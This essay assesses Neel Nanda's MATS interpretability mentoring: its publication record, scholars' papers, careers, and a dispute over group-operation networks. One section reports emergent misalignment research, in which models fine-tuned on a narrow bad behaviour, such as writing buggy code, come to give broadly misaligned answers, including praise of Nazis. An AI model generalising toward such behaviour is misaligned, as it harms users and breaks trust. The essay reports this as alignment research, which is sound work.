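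Nanda wrote in one place that all his recent scholars had published their research-phase paper, as joint first authors, at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the main machine learning conferences, and in another that almost all had published at least one such paper. The second claim is easier to believe, because he added that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review. Neither claim can also hold for his earlier scholars, since 15 papers with two lead authors each would cover at most 30 of the 50 people.

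ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, an index of his publications, supports the figure of 15. It lists 46 publications up to mid-2026, but it counts workshop versions separately. Excluding workshop and journal papers leaves 24, of which 17 had come out by August 2025. Two of those 17, his own modular addition paper and one by his DeepMind team, weren't scholars' work, which leaves 15. Another seven have appeared since, five of them at ICLR 2026, so the total is now 22 if scholars led all seven.

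### Papers from 2025

Some of the summer 2025 scholars worked on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model trained to write buggy code may begin to praise Nazis. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Anna Soligo and Edward Turner (not the Turner who runs Team Shard) showed that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, even when training makes only a small change to the model by adding a single rank-one adapter.

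A rank-one adapter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of a column and a row of numbers, giving W + baᵀ. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, so researchers have far less to search through when looking for what changed inside the model.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sport. The models gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect, but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly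 make models misaligned and then aligned again. The basic finding still holds, but as of November 2026 researchers disagreed about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

In a related project, Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and their co-authors tried to prevent the problem without changing the training data. They removed an unwanted concept from the model's internal activity during training. If h is the activity at some point in the network and d is a direction of length one that represents the concept, they replace h with h − (h·d)d, which has no component along d. The model then has to learn without using that concept. The difficulty is that somebody has to guess beforehand which concept will cause trouble. Nanda chose this project as a highlight of the stream, but ML Anthology lists it only at workshops, so it isn't among the 15.

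Other scholars studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked in *Thought Anchors* which sentences of the working determine the final answer. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect attempt, giving 20 pieces of working that averaged 144 sentences each.

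To measure how much a sentence mattered, they had the model continue writing 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they excluded continuations in which the model wrote nearly the same sentence again. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers, which is zero when the distributions match and grows as they differ. If the model got the right answer in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence would matter a lot.

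Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did calculations. An older method, in which researchers interrupt the model and demand an immediate answer, had ranked calculations highest. The two methods can differ because a calculation may change the model's current answer even though the plan had already made that calculation inevitable. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first headed for 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. Deciding to go back and check helps more here than repeating the multiplication.

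Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to each sentence to see which later sentences changed. The results agreed with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 cases, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. The main study is small. Its idea has lasted better than any single number in it, and Macar and Bogdan published a follow-up at ICLR 2026.

### Earlier papers and what followed

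The stream's best-known papers before 2025 were about how models represent and process information. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find components that were active when a model read the name of a basketball player, film, city or song it knew facts about, and others that were active for names it didn't know. Amplifying an "unknown" component made a 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and also refuse to answer about a famous player. Amplifying a "known" component made the model invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

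Several of the same researchers later built a detector for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, without sparse autoencoders. On a 70-billion-parameter model, their best detector had a 90% chance of ranking a random invented item above a random real one, compared with 71% for a method that needs more computation. Another language model labeled the training examples, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, so the detector was trained on somewhat unreliable labels.

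*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaced one type of layer in a network with a transcoder, a wider substitute in which few components are active at once. This makes it easier to trace how one component affects another. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. Nanda calls this the first paper on transcoders, nine months ahead of Anthropic's better-known ones. In biology, *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied the method to a model of individual cells.

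Another paper from the stream, on how models refuse harmful requests, appeared at NeurIPS 2024. Nanda says it inspired projects at several frontier labs.

### Three careers

Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels were already experienced when they became scholars, and both went on to work for Nanda at DeepMind. Conmy led the applied interpretability team there before he moved to Anthropic. Engels co-wrote an ICML 2025 paper on whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Joseph Bloom, who has a double degree in computational biology and statistics, was a scholar in winter 2023–24. MATS now lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, so he is probably one of the two team leaders Nanda counted.

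Conmy and Engels would probably have had good careers in the field anyway, and a job offer from their own mentor isn't independent evidence of what they learned.

The five summer 2025 scholars who arrived with little interpretability experience are a better test. Nanda says that halfway through the programme, some of them had contributed to the work on emergent misalignment or reasoning models. Earlier training in the field can't explain much of that, though general ability may explain a lot, since the selection was so hard.

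### How much is due to the mentoring

Nobody knows what these people would have done without Nanda. The best available comparison would be between scholars who only just got in and applicants who only just missed. If Nanda ranked everyone in the exploration phase, MATS could compare those ranked fifth to eighth with those ranked ninth to twelfth. Over six cohorts, each group would have 24 people. The comparison would understate the benefit of a place, because Nanda also helps some people who miss out write papers, but it would be much more informative than a list of successes.

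Timing also helped, because the field was growing so fast that a capable person who joined early had a good chance of getting an interpretability job with or without a famous mentor.

It's also hard to say how much of each paper is Nanda's. Conmy was an equal senior author of *Thought Anchors*, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored the entity paper. Cameron Holmes, a co-author of the hallucination detector paper, gave MATS as his affiliation. MATS also provides the money, the computing and the other scholars. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited it with improving their research or technical skills. Alumni also credited it with benefits that can help someone get a job without making them better at research, with 30 citing a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

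The figures for MATS as a whole provide a rough baseline. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives totals from around the end of 2025, and MATS has since published higher ones.

| Group | People | Papers | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's scholars, August 2025 | 50 | more than 30 | about 0.6 |
| All of MATS, around the end of 2025 | 446 | more than 150 | about 0.34 |
| All of MATS, 2026 | 631 | more than 220 | about 0.35 |

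Nanda's scholars seem to publish nearly twice as many papers per person as MATS scholars overall. But MATS also trains people in governance and security, who may have less reason to write research papers, and its totals include people who have only just finished. Nanda's 30 papers may also include some by people who never got past the exploration phase and so aren't among his 50 scholars. He helped eight to ten such people in one cohort. Since they do their sprints in pairs, they may account for only about five papers, and excluding those would lower his rate from 0.6 to about 0.5 papers per scholar. On the other hand, his scholars write in pairs, which makes it harder to reach a high number of papers per person.

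The gap in top-conference papers looks larger. Among the 106 alumni whose answers MATS broke down by cohort, about a third reported a paper at a top conference. For cohorts up to summer 2024, which had had more time to publish, the share was nearly half. Nanda claims that almost all his recent scholars have one as joint first author. These figures aren't directly comparable either. Successful alumni are more likely to answer a survey, which pushes the MATS figure up, but MATS counted blank answers as "no", which pushes it down. Interpretability papers also suit machine learning conferences better than governance work does.

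Career figures are even harder to compare. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, including at nonprofits, in government and at universities. Nanda's figure of seven out of 50, or 14%, counts only people who do interpretability at frontier labs. His record shows that people can do very good research under this arrangement, but not how much of their success they owe to him. Selection alone could explain a large part of the gap.

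### The dispute over group operations

A conference paper can also be wrong. The 15 probably include *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), an early scholar's paper that began with Nanda's puzzle about permutations. The paper trained small networks to combine two reorderings of the same objects into one. Five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, so the network has to pick one of 120 answers.

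They claimed that the networks used a more general version of the method Nanda had found for modular addition. The network turns each permutation a into a matrix ρ(a) and multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) to get ρ(ab). It then scores every possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at the correct sum. In their main network, scores of this form accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs, and removing the rest did not hurt performance.

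In August 2023 Nanda told The Inside View that the algorithm "might have just been completely wrong". He hadn't yet read a claimed rebuttal and was leaving Chughtai to find out whether the algorithm was wrong. The rebuttal was probably an early version of the work that Stander, Yu and colleagues published in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They used the same set-up and, apart from one trivial case, found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices.

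Stander and colleagues argued that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that send 1 to 5. A neuron adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, and the two cancel when the combined permutation is in the set. For five objects there are 25 such sets, and knowing which ones a permutation belongs to is enough to identify it.

This explanation relies on the difference between zero and nonzero values, so a neuron should work better if it stops ignoring negative totals. When Stander and colleagues made that change, the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix explanation gave no reason to expect this improvement. In their acknowledgements, they thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

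Their explanation was also incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, which explains why both patterns appear. They tested this account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks, they proved at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of them. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

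Later theory supports part of the 2023 paper. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified network each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, one of the basic families of matrices that the 2023 paper described. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks that start from very small weights learn these representations one at a time. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda were therefore right that networks learn these representations, but their account of how the network combines them was at best incomplete.

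Closer supervision might not have prevented the mistake, because Nanda was involved with the algorithm from the start and co-authored the paper. He told The Inside View that a guest at the party where he raised the puzzle had sent him the first draft of the algorithm. ICML accepted the original paper in 2023 and the rebuttal in 2024, so peer review didn't settle the matter.
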